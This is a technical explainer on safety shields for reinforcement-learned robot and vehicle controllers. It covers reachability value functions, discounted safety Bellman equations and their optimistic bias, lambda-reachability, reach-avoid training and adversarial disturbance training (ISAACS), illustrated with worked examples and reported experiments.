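# Safety shields for learned control policies: reachability values as training objectives, constraints and runtime filters

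## What a safety value function measures and what a shield does with it

A safety shield monitors an automatic controller while it runs and replaces only those actions that would make an accident unavoidable. Robotics papers also call it a safety filter. Researchers often attach shields to controllers learned by trial and error, because such a controller can perform very well and still do something disastrous in a situation that its training did not cover.

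A shield has to detect danger before an accident happens, so it needs a measure of how safe the present situation is. One such measure is the safety value function, which gives the smallest safety margin that will occur if the system acts as safely as it can from then on. The value is positive when the system can still avoid an accident and negative when it no longer can, even if nothing has collided yet.

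### How a computer learns a policy

The state of a system, written s, is a list of numbers sufficient to predict how the system will move next. For a car in a single lane, these could be its position and speed. An action, written a, is whatever the controller can set at each time step, such as the braking force. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. At each time step the learning program tries an action, and the environment, often a simulator, returns the next state and a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many attempts the program shifts the policy towards actions that lead to a higher total reward. It normally discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

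This procedure does not guarantee safety. The program has to try actions to learn what they do, and some will be harmful. A designer can subtract reward for unsafe actions, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy may still choose one even when it acts on the best of its learned knowledge.

Many current methods use two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which takes in a state and outputs an action. The critic takes in a state, or a state and an action, and estimates how well things will go from there. Training fits the critic to recorded steps and then adjusts the actor towards actions the critic scores highly. A safety critic has the same structure as the critic in ordinary reinforcement learning but estimates the safety value instead of future reward.

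### The margin now and the margin to come

The designer of a shield first defines the failure set, the states that the system must never enter, such as those in which a robot touches an obstacle. The safety margin g(s) measures how far the current state s is from failure. It is negative in the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. The margin is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle, but it can cover several dangers at once. For emergency manoeuvres on slippery roads, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the gap between car and obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability, so that in effect the worse of the two determines the margin.

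The margin describes one instant. The safety value looks at everything that follows:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of g(s_t) ], starting from s₀ = s

In the formula, a policy's score is the smallest margin that ever occurs when the policy runs forever from s, and V(s) is the best score any policy can get. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards over time, so an hour of comfortable driving can outweigh one crash. Taking the minimum prevents this because the score depends only on the worst moment.

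The times in the formula include the present, so V(s) cannot exceed g(s). The gap between them is the part of the margin that the system is already bound to lose because of its own motion.

The action version, Q(s,a), is the value of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. If s′ is the next state, then Q(s,a) = min{ g(s), V(s′) }, and V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) over all available actions. Together, these equations define V in terms of its value one step later, which makes it computable. Programs that learn V from experience solve a slightly different equation with a discount factor, because the exact one is not a contraction, a mathematical property that such learning relies on, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

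The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set, and from each of them some policy avoids failure forever. In the region between this set and the failure set, g is still positive but V is already negative, so the system has not failed yet but no policy can prevent it from failing. Roboticists call these inevitable collision states. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the same region "dangerous" when an adverse environment can force the failure.

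The maximal safe set is an invariant set, meaning that from any state inside it some control keeps the system inside. It excludes only states from which the system can't be kept safe. Smaller invariant sets are easy to find. For example, a robot standing still among motionless obstacles is safe as long as it never moves, as Hsu and colleagues remark, but it can do little useful work. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which every path the aircraft could fly, continued indefinitely, eventually hits something.

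Wind, worn motors and errors in the model also affect the system. Control theorists group these as a disturbance and often plan for the worst case within a set limit. V is then the best margin the controller can secure against the worst disturbance within that limit. If V is non-negative, the controller can keep the system safe against any disturbance within the limit, but not necessarily against stronger ones.

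In all of these definitions, positive values are safe and negative values are unsafe. Some papers measure violation instead of margin, which reverses the signs. Jiang and colleagues do this, as does the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024). Flipping the sign of such a formula and swapping its maximums and minimums makes it comparable with V.

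### A car in front of a wall

For one simple system, pencil and paper are enough to find V. A car drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b. The margin g is just d. The safest policy is to brake as hard as possible, which brings the car to rest after v²/(2b) metres, so

V = d − v²/(2b)

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives this formula for a robot moving along a line. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses it with the opposite sign for a car in an emergency stop.

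Take v = 10 m/s and b = 5 m/s². The stopping distance is 10 m. At d = 12 m the value is +2 m, and under full braking the car comes to rest 2 m short of the wall. At d = 8 m the value is −2 m. There has been no contact, there are 8 m of empty road ahead, and the car will still hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s whatever the driver does. (The −2 m is where the car would come to rest if the wall let it through.)

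Q shows how little time it can take to get from one situation to the other. Suppose the car is 12 m away, may also accelerate at up to 5 m/s², and chooses an action that lasts a tenth of a second:

| Action for 0.1 s | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 11.025 m | 9.5 m/s | +2.00 m |
| Hold speed | 11.000 m | 10.0 m/s | +1.00 m |
| Accelerate fully | 10.975 m | 10.5 m/s | −0.05 m |

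The three distances differ by at most 5 cm, so a rule based only on distance would treat the outcomes as practically the same. But according to the safety value, the last action has just made a crash unavoidable.

The formula also shows how much V depends on the model used to compute it. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 20 m, and the car at 12 m has a value of −8 m instead of +2 m. A shield that assumes dry-road braking would still compute +2 m.

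A controller that plans only a few steps ahead, without V, can fail to prevent a crash. Yang and colleagues tested such a controller on their version of the car. It repeatedly planned a short stretch of driving, kept the distance from going negative within that stretch, and otherwise braked as gently as possible. When the stretch was short, some cars crashed even though they had started inside the maximal safe set, because the wall came into the plan too late for braking to help. Longer plans prevented more of these crashes. V accounts for the entire future in a single number, which is its main attraction for a controller that has to act within milliseconds.

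The braking car is also a standard test for learned safety functions. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) uses it because the exact safe states and safest actions are available for comparison.

### Two policies and a switch

A shielded system contains two policies. The main policy pursues the task, such as reaching a destination quickly, and may have been trained without any regard for safety. The shield policy aims only to keep the system out of the failure set. If Q is exact, the shield policy picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) in every state.

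At each time step, the main policy proposes an action a, and the shield computes the action's safety value, Q(s,a). If the value is at or above a threshold, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the shield policy's action, and the step counts as an override. The threshold can be zero if the value function is exact, but practical shields usually set it higher. They also differ in how they switch between the two policies.

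Suppose the car's main policy commands a constant 10 m/s. At 12 m from the wall, the shield allows this. After 0.2 s the car is 10 m from the wall, V has dropped to zero, and holding speed for another 0.1 s would give Q = −1 m. The shield therefore overrides the policy and brakes fully, which keeps V at exactly zero until the car stops with its bumper at the wall. An exact shield intervenes only when braking can no longer be delayed, but a threshold of zero leaves no margin for error, which makes it unsuitable for a real car.

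The shield's guarantee follows from a short proof. Suppose V(s) ≥ 0. If the main policy's action has Q(s,a) ≥ 0, the next state is also in the maximal safe set. Otherwise the shield policy acts, and its action has Q(s,a) = V(s) ≥ 0, so the next state is again in the set. By induction, the system never fails, however bad the main policy is. Hsu and colleagues state the general version, with disturbances, and point out that one team can therefore build the shield without knowing the task while another trains the main policy without worrying about safety. The proof requires the exact V and a correct model of the system, so it does not cover a neural network that is close to V most of the time.

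Filtering actions in this way is one of three uses of the safety value. The value can also be the objective that the shield policy is trained to maximise. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one safety critic and one shield policy for several two-armed robots. They trained on four of their five robot types at a time, and the two networks still lowered the collision rate on the fifth, which was left out of training.

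The third use is as a constraint on the main policy. Training maximizes reward among policies that keep the safety value on the safe side, so the main policy learns to stay out of doomed states. For their slippery-road manoeuvres, Jiang and colleagues estimated the safety value from recordings of real cars in extreme driving, turned it into a cost, and trained the main policy under a limit on that cost. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the policy reached the goal more often and kept larger margins than the methods they compared it with. Because the constraint acts only during training, it can't stop a bad action afterwards, so it complements a filter but can't replace one.

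### Grids and finite models

The mathematics predates modern reinforcement learning. In the 1950s and 60s, Rufus Isaacs studied games at the RAND Corporation in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. According to Hsu and colleagues, his central observation was that the yes-or-no question of capture is easier to handle as a question of degree, where the pursuer tries to minimize the closest distance between the two and the evader tries to maximize it. If a disturbance replaces the pursuer and g replaces the distance, the evader's problem is the one that defines V.

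Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes V on a grid of states. It is named after the differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time. The program first enters the margin g at every grid point. It then works backwards in time, in each round replacing every entry with the smaller of the margin at that point and the best value that any action can reach one step later. After k rounds, the table holds the worst margin over the next k steps under the best choice of actions. When the entries stop changing, the table holds V up to numerical error.

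The table becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 grid points per variable, the braking car needs 10,000 entries, while a system with six variables needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, as do Ganai and colleagues. Derajić puts it at five or six, with computing times of seconds to minutes. A drone whose model includes its tilt and rotation exceeds that limit. Derajić also notes that each table is valid for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves needs a new computation for every new obstacle.

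The term "shield" comes from formal verification, a different tradition whose methods prove that a system meets a written specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought it into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They describe the environment by a coarse model with finitely many states and treat safety as a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model permits. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the algorithm for solving such a game. It starts with the set of unsafe states and keeps adding every state from which the environment can force the system into that set. The states still outside that set at the end are the finite counterpart of the maximal safe set, and the shield forbids only actions that lead out of them.

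Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep any setting for at least three seconds. Solving the game, which has 602 states, produces a shield that prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close again. A tank at 95 litres whose valve has just opened is in the same position as the car at 8 m. The tank hasn't overflowed, but no later action can guarantee that it won't.

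Koenighofer and colleagues report that such methods now handle models with billions of states, partly by leaving out details irrelevant to safety. Some variants bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. The guarantee holds only while the real environment behaves in ways the model allows, and someone has to write that model. A finite-model shield with an absolute guarantee sorts actions into safe and unsafe, which is all a filter needs. V can also serve as a training objective because it is a graded number, which a learning program can use to measure whether a small change to a policy has made it safer.

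Grid methods could not compute V for systems with more than six state variables. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) proposed approximating V with reinforcement learning instead, in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists results from that work on a system with 18 state variables, and from a 2022 method on one with 112, most of them laser scanner readings.

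## Learning the safety value from experience

A grid program computes V by working through every state in turn. A learning program has only the states that the system passed through, so it needs a rule that improves its estimate of V using one recorded step at a time.

The previous section's equations for Q and V combine into a single recursion. The margin now, g(s), is the same whatever the controller does next, so the best action is the one that leads to the next state s′ with the highest value:

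V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

One way to use this recursion is to guess V, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new guess, and repeat. Grid methods do this starting from V = g, which leads to the right answer. But a neural network starts from arbitrary outputs, and the same procedure can then converge to a wrong answer.

### Why the exact recursion can get stuck

A car parked 5 m from a wall can stay there forever, so its true value is 5 m. Staying leads back to the same state, so the recursion becomes V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 satisfies. An initial guess of 9 drops to 5 at the first update, but a guess of −3 never changes.

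The same happens in larger systems. If a function satisfies the recursion in every state, a controller can always move to the next state with the highest function value. That value then never falls, and the margin never drops below it. The function therefore can't exceed the true V, so the true V is the largest of many solutions. A function equal to −1000 in every state is also a solution if no margin is that low, and a shield built on it would override every action.

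The missing property is contraction. An update rule is a contraction if applying it to any two guesses multiplies the largest gap between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. The exact recursion never widens the gap, but it may not shrink it. For the parked car, guesses of −3 and 2 stay 5 apart after every update.

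### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Fisac and colleagues restored the contraction by mixing some of the present margin into every update:

V(s) = (1−γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }, with γ below 1

The proof takes four steps. Let two guesses differ by at most D in any state.

1. The term (1−γ) g(s) is the same for both guesses and cancels when one subtracts them.
2. The two maximums over actions differ by at most D, because the guesses differ by at most D at every possible next state.
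3. Taking the minimum of each with the same number g(s) cannot widen the gap.
4. Multiplying by γ leaves a gap of at most γD.

For the parked car, the equation's only solution is V = 5. With γ = 0.9, each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 5, so a guess of −3 becomes −2.2, then −1.48.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1−γ it ends now, and only the present margin counts. Otherwise the score is the smaller of the present margin and the value of what follows. Training doesn't require actually stopping the robot at random. The imagined ending ties every estimate to a measured margin, which the exact recursion failed to do for the parked car.

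### Training a critic on recorded steps

The learning program stores each step as a state s, an action a, a margin g(s) and a next state s′. It then draws stored steps at random and computes a target for each:

y = (1−γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) }

Training moves the critic's output Q(s,a) towards y. Suppose the margin is 2, the best next action has an estimated value of −0.5, and γ is 0.9. The target y is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25. If the critic outputs 0.4, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.335.

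The update needs no model of the system, and it can use steps recorded under any policy because the target uses the best next action rather than the one that was taken. If there are only a few possible actions, the program can evaluate each one to find the best. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a second network has to output the best action, and that network becomes the shield policy.

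The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is fast but can be unstable, because the target changes whenever the critic does. To reduce this instability, Hsu and colleagues use the current network to choose a′ and a separate target copy to compute its value. For a version of the equation that also includes a goal to reach, they prove that learning converges if the program stores Q in a finite table, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers its learning rate on a suitable schedule. The proof does not extend to neural networks, where correcting the output for one state also changes it for others.

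Random transitions cause a different problem, because the critic averages over their outcomes. Suppose the margin is 4 and an action leads with equal probability to a next state with value +4 or one with value −2. With γ close to 1, the targets average about +1, so the critic gives a positive value to an action that ends in failure half the time. Ganai and colleagues warn that in random environments the recursion yields an expected worst violation, which is of little use for a constraint that must always hold. Critics that estimate the probability of failure from binary labels avoid this particular averaging.

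### Discounting errs on the dangerous side

The discounting that makes the update a contraction also introduces a systematic error. The right-hand side of the discounted equation is a weighted average of g(s) and min{ g(s), max V(s′) }, so it can't be lower than the second term, which is the exact update. Starting from the true V, repeated discounted updates therefore never lower it, and the discounted value is never below the true value. It also never exceeds g. At γ = 0 it equals g, so the critic measures only the current distance to failure.

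Consider a system that can no longer avoid failure and will pass through the margins 3, 2, 1 and −1, then stay at −1. The true value is −1 at every step. Working backwards through the equation gives:

| γ | Value at margin 3 | At margin 2 | At margin 1 | At margin −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.54 | −0.08 | −0.60 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.17 | −0.52 | −0.80 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −0.91 | −0.95 | −0.98 | −1 |
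| True value | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At γ = 0.8 the first state is a false-safe state. The critic's value of +0.54 is the exact solution of its equation, so approximation error is not the cause. The value turns negative one step later, but by then it is too late for a shield to act, perhaps by many steps.

The braking car from the previous section needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. With steps of 0.1 s, the discounted value changes sign at 9.9 m for γ = 0.999, at 9.3 m for γ = 0.99 and at 5.2 m for γ = 0.9. So at γ = 0.9, even an exact solution of the equation gives a positive value to a car that is 6 m from the wall and will hit it at more than 6 m/s under full braking.

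These numbers also depend on the control frequency, because γ is applied per step, not per second. If the same car chose its actions every 0.01 s, the value would change sign at about 5.6 m instead of 9.3 m with γ = 0.99. A discount factor copied from a robot with a lower control frequency can therefore be badly wrong.

The direction of the error is specific to pure avoidance. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted value for reaching a goal without failing on the way errs on the cautious side for every discount factor γ. They note that the equation for pure avoidance has no such guarantee.

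### Raising γ during training

The error disappears as γ approaches 1, but so does the contraction. At γ = 0.9, about 7 rounds of updates over all states are enough to halve the worst error in the initial guess. At γ = 0.99 it can take 69 rounds, and at γ = 0.999 nearly 700. If the critic adds an error of up to ε in each round, these errors can build up to ε/(1−γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 1000ε at γ = 0.999.

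Researchers usually compromise by annealing γ, which means starting it low and raising it gradually. The first solution is close to g and easy to learn, and each solution is a good starting guess for the next. Hsu and colleagues let γ approach 1 in this way and found that deep networks could approximate the value function of a simple navigation problem, with some errors near the boundary of the set. However, the critic is most optimistic at the start, so a shield that relies on it then will let through actions that the final critic would reject.

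Annealing does not remove the conflict either. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict as a coupling, in which a single parameter controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of its result. Several recent formulations try to separate these two effects.

### Discounting without changing the sign

One option is to discount the future margins themselves. If the margin t steps from now counts as γᵗ g(s_t), a negative margin remains negative however far away it is, because γᵗ is positive. The recursion becomes

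V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }

This is also a contraction with factor γ. With γ = 0.8, it gives a value of −0.51 at the start of the trajectory with margins 3, 2, 1 and −1, while the equation of Fisac and colleagues gave +0.54.

The idea goes back to Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* showed that a numerical approximation to their value is the only fixed point of a contraction. Ganai and colleagues present the recursion in the form above, with the opposite sign. They add that the equation of Fisac and colleagues contracts more tightly, so learning can converge faster, and that the two equations are the same if the margin records only whether the system has failed.

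El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, argue that the formulation of Akametalu and colleagues only approximates the true set. They build on a discounted value function from control theory whose sign identifies the set exactly, and supply the update rule it lacked. They prove that this rule is a contraction whose only fixed point is that value function. They develop the theory for reaching a target and state that the avoidance version follows by replacing minimization over controls with maximization. If one checks the margin once per time step, their rule reduces to the recursion above, so the disagreement over the older formulation does not affect that recursion.

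This formulation gets the sign exactly right but loses the margin. For the parked car the recursion is V = min{5, γV}, and its only solution is zero. With an infinite horizon, every state in the maximal safe set has a value of zero, because a bounded margin multiplied by γᵗ shrinks to zero. A car 5 m from danger and a car 50 m from danger both get the value 0, and a shield with a threshold above zero would reject every action. On the unsafe side, a failure of depth 1 that is 100 steps away has a value of only −0.37 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 the value is −0.00003, which no neural network will reliably distinguish from zero. El-Hajj and colleagues also treat finite horizons, for which safe states keep a positive value, though a long horizon makes it small.

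Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, abandon the minimum over time altogether. They define a travel cost h that is zero outside a target set and negative inside it, and add up its discounted values along the trajectory. If the target is the failure set and the controller maximizes the sum, the recursion is

V(s) = max over a of [ h(s,a) + γ V(s′) ]

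This is the standard equation of reinforcement learning with h as the reward, so existing programs can solve it without modification. The sum of rewards is zero if the system can avoid failure and negative if it can't. Safe driving earns zero reward, so it can't offset a crash the way it can in an ordinary sum of rewards.

Here too, all safe states have the value zero. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the boundary of the set numerically degenerate, and they had to overlay the boundary from a conventional solution to display it. Once failure is certain, the sum also makes the controller limit the discounted total violation instead of the deepest violation, so it may allow a harder collision if the collision comes later or ends sooner.

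### Looking further ahead than one step

Chen and colleagues keep the minimum over time and change how far each update looks. The one-step target passes news of a failure back by a single step per update, so a fall 100 steps away takes at least 100 rounds of updates to reach the critic's estimate for the present. Their method, λ-Reachability, draws a random number of steps n for each update and takes the lowest margin that the system actually recorded over those n steps. With probability δⁿ it also includes the critic's estimate for the state at the end of the stretch, and otherwise it ignores that estimate. In the sign convention used here, the target is

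y = min{ g(s_t), …, g(s_{t+n−1}), V(s_{t+n}) }, with the last term present only with probability δⁿ

The average n is 1/(1−λ), so λ = 0.99 means looking ahead 100 steps on average. The contraction comes from δ and the accuracy from λ. Two estimates of V can give different targets only when the last term is present, so the contraction factor is the average of δⁿ. At λ = δ = 0.99 this is about 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the one-step equation at γ = 0.99. On the trajectory with margins 3, 2, 1 and −1, the value at the start is about −0.998 instead of −0.91. The remaining error still makes states look safer than they are, because ignoring the last term can only raise the target.

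Unlike Q-learning, the method evaluates one given policy. A negative value means that this policy will fail from the current state, though a better policy might avoid the failure. The recorded stretches must come from that same policy, so old data from other policies are less useful. Chen and colleagues suggest using their targets in methods that also train a policy, but their experiments do not include this.

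They tested the critic on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. The tasks were walking on flat ground, walking on slopes and stairs, and walking while avoiding moving obstacles. They pushed the robot or threw balls at it to provoke failures. The comparison critic used the discounted equation with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. Another critic learned directly from the outcomes of complete trajectories, which Chen and colleagues treat as an upper reference because such labels are hard to obtain outside controlled tests. The table gives the share of states that the critic judged safe among those from which the robot later failed:

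| Task | λ-Reachability (λ = 0.99) | Discounted equation | Complete trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Obstacles, simulated | 6.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Obstacles, real robot | 30.5% | 72.2% | 23.2% |

In the simulated tasks, the λ-Reachability critic also used at least 98% of the available warning time on average, compared with about 22% for the discounted equation.

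The bias of the discount explains little of this gap. With λ = 0, the new method also looks one step ahead but without the weighted average that causes the bias, and it did about as badly in simulation (47.4% on flat ground) as the discounted equation. Slow propagation is the more likely cause. Chen and colleagues trained for 2,000 update steps, so the table shows how fast the methods learn more than their final performance. Speed matters in practice, but a one-step critic might miss fewer than half of the failures after much longer training.

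On the real robot the advantage shrank. On flat ground, a much shorter lookahead (λ = 0.5, two steps on average) did slightly better than λ = 0.99, but even this critic gave a safe value to 18.8% of the states that led to a fall. Chen and colleagues suspect that a long lookahead learned in simulation depends on predictable futures, which noisy body sensors do not provide.

### Learned values beside exact solutions

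Learned safety values can be checked directly on small systems, where a grid program or geometry gives the true answer. Fisac and colleagues validated their Q-learning results against analytic and numerical solutions before moving to larger systems. El-Hajj and colleagues report that their operator gives results that agree closely with grid solutions, with matching boundaries.

Solanki and colleagues trained a network to compute the travel-cost value for a point that moves along a line under a bounded force. The state variables are position and speed, and the target is a disc in that two-dimensional space. Compared with a numerical solution at 201 × 201 grid points, the network's mean error was about 0.02 and its largest about 0.10. Both solutions used the same discount, so the comparison measures how well the network solves the equation, not how far the boundary of the set has shifted. Near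 that boundary, where the value fades to zero, an error of 0.02 can easily change the sign. For systems with four and six variables, they tracked only the network's error in satisfying the underlying differential equation, which decreased during training.

Hsu and colleagues examined the sign of the learned value, which is what a shield uses. They tested a car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and must reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The learned value did not match the analytic one accurately. They then compared the critic's predictions with what happened when the learned policy drove. The false-success rate covers states where the critic predicted success but the policy failed. It was 7.9% for a car with a wide turning circle and 6.6% for a more agile one. It rose to 20% for a simulated lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars, both with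 six state variables.

The discounted equation for these tasks errs on the side of caution, so its exact solution would contain no false successes. All the false successes in these experiments came from the networks and their training, including policies that failed to achieve what the critic had predicted. Choosing a better equation removes one source of false-safe states, but approximation alone produced many here.

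For larger systems there is no grid solution to compare with. Chen and colleagues had to label their humanoid's states from finite recordings, and they assumed that a robot still upright at the end of a recording would stay upright. They note that this assumption can fail, so some states they labeled safe may be unsafe.

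## Training the shield policy to maximise the safety value

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint torques, the shield policy is an actor network trained to output the action with the highest Q(s,a).

To train the actor, the program gives it a stored state s, receives an action a, and uses the critic to compute how a small increase in each component of a would change Q(s,a). It then adjusts the actor's parameters to move the action in the direction that raises Q. Because Q estimates the lowest future margin, the actor learns to make that margin as large as possible.

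### Ranking by the worst moment

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes, with these margins in metres at five successive steps:

| Route | Margins | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the room, clipping a table | 5, 4, −0.2, 4, 5 | 17.8 | −0.2 |
| Along the wall | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |

A policy trained on the sum would cross the room and hit the table, while a policy trained on the minimum would follow the wall. Adding a collision penalty above 12.8 to the sum would make that policy follow the wall too. But if both runs went on for ten more steps, at 5 m in the open room and 1 m along the wall, the penalty would have to exceed 52.8, whereas the minimum needs no penalty tuning.

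However, the worst-margin objective does not reward reaching any destination. It also covers an infinite future, which no simulation can check in full. Both problems become easier if the shield policy must bring the system to a known safe state, for example by stopping a car on the hard shoulder.

### Reaching a safe target

The reach-avoid objective of Hsu and colleagues adds a target set and a target margin ℓ(s), which is zero or positive inside the target and negative outside. A run succeeds if it reaches the target without failing on the way. In the sign convention used here, the value satisfies

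V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

The inner maximum compares stopping here, which scores ℓ(s), with going on to the best next state. The outer minimum caps the result at the present safety margin. The discounted version is

V(s) = (1−γ) min{ g(s), ℓ(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

If γ is again the probability that the episode continues, discounting lowers the reach-avoid value, because an episode that ends early counts as a success only if the system is already in the target. Discounting raises the avoidance value, because under pure avoidance an episode that ends early counts as a success unless the system has already failed.

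For example, a system far from any obstacle whose target margins will be −3, −2, −1 and then +1 from then on has a true value of +1 throughout. With γ = 0.8, the discounted values are −0.54, +0.08, +0.60 and +1. These are the values for the doomed trajectory in the previous section with their signs reversed, so a shield using them would override too early instead of too late. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states with a non-negative value only grows as γ rises and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set.

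The main comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning used a point that drifted steadily upwards and could only steer left, right or straight on. It had to reach a box without hitting obstacles. The ordinary version received a reward of 1 for reaching the box and a penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 1, it learned a reasonable policy, but it often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid version, which also had a higher final success rate over 50 training runs.

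In a second layout, two thin obstacles blocked the way. The ordinary policies failed to steer around them from the region directly below, even when training episodes ended at a collision. The reach-avoid policy was right almost everywhere except near the upper boundary of the set. The comparison is slightly uneven because the ordinary policies used γ = 0.95 and the reach-avoid policy used γ = 0.9999, and a low γ also makes distant obstacles count for less.

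### Arriving too fast to stay

The reach-avoid value does not depend on what happens after the system reaches the target. A car that drives through the target at full speed and then crashes counts as a success, so a reach-avoid policy is a sound shield only if the system can remain safe after reaching the target.

Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, therefore train in two stages. They first learn the invariant set inside the target, which is the set of states from which some control can keep the system safely in the target forever. They then use this smaller set as the target of a reach-avoid problem, and switch to the staying policy on arrival. They tested the method on a simulated air taxi with 18 state variables and a tractor that must stay beside a moving harvester. An ordinary reach-avoid policy reached the target safely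 in 98.9% of air taxi runs and 100% of tractor runs, but stayed there in 0% and 73.5%. The two-stage method reached the target safely and stayed there in 93.0% and 99.3%. All the runs started in states that the method's own value function had classed as feasible, so in the 7% of air taxi runs that failed, either the classification was wrong or the policy failed from a feasible state.

### A controller and an adversary

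If the shield policy must also withstand a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, the recursion for the safety value becomes

V(s) = max over a of min over w of min{ g(s), V(s′) }

The controller chooses a first, and the disturbance then takes the most harmful value within its bound. This assumption is cautious because real wind does not react to the controls.

Training on random disturbances, known as domain randomisation, prepares a controller for typical conditions, but random draws rarely produce the worst sequence of gusts. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, instead train a second actor to cause failures. Their method, also called ISAACS, uses three networks: a critic Q(s,a,w), a controller and a disturbance policy. The program first trains the controller without any disturbance and then trains the disturbance against that fixed controller. After this preparation, it repeats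 the following loop:

1. Draw a starting state, and pick a disturbance policy from a leaderboard of past versions. Versions that have caused more failures come up more often.
2. Run the current controller against it in a simulator. At each step, store the state, both actions, the next state s′ and its margin g(s′).
3. Draw stored steps at random and move the critic's output towards y = (1−γ) g(s′) + γ min{ g(s′), Q(s′,a′,w′) }, where a′ and w′ are the actions that the current policies choose at s′.
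4. Adjust the disturbance network towards actions that lower Q.
5. After several such updates, adjust the controller network once towards actions that raise Q.
6. Periodically add the current version of each policy to its leaderboard, play it against the stored opponents, and drop the version with the worst record if the leaderboard is full.

Updating the controller less often gives the disturbance time to adapt to it, which imitates the order of the max and the min. The leaderboard keeps the controller from specialising against a single opponent. Both actors also receive a bonus for varied actions, and this bonus shrinks during training.

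The target in step 3 uses g(s′) rather than g(s), so this Q is the value of the next state. This helps the actor, for example, when a car is leaving a tight spot. The car's current margin is then its lowest, so a Q capped at g(s) would be the same for every action that leads away from the obstacle, while the value of the next state still differs between those actions.

### How close ISAACS came to the exact solution

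The test system was a small simulated race car on a straight road with five obstacles. Its five state variables were few enough for a grid program to compute the exact value and the worst disturbance. The grid held about 91 million numbers and took up 0.7 GB, while the networks took up 284 KB.

The critic erred far more often on the side of caution, with a false-unsafe rate of 20.4% and a false-safe rate of 1.4%. Despite the low false-safe rate, the controller failed against the exact worst disturbance from 10.4% of the states that an ideal controller could have kept safe.

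Hsu and colleagues also varied the strength of the disturbance. Controllers trained without disturbances or with random ones deteriorated quickly as the disturbance grew stronger. Controllers trained against an adversary were more robust when the disturbance bound used in training was larger, and at the largest bound the learned controller was about as robust as the exact one.

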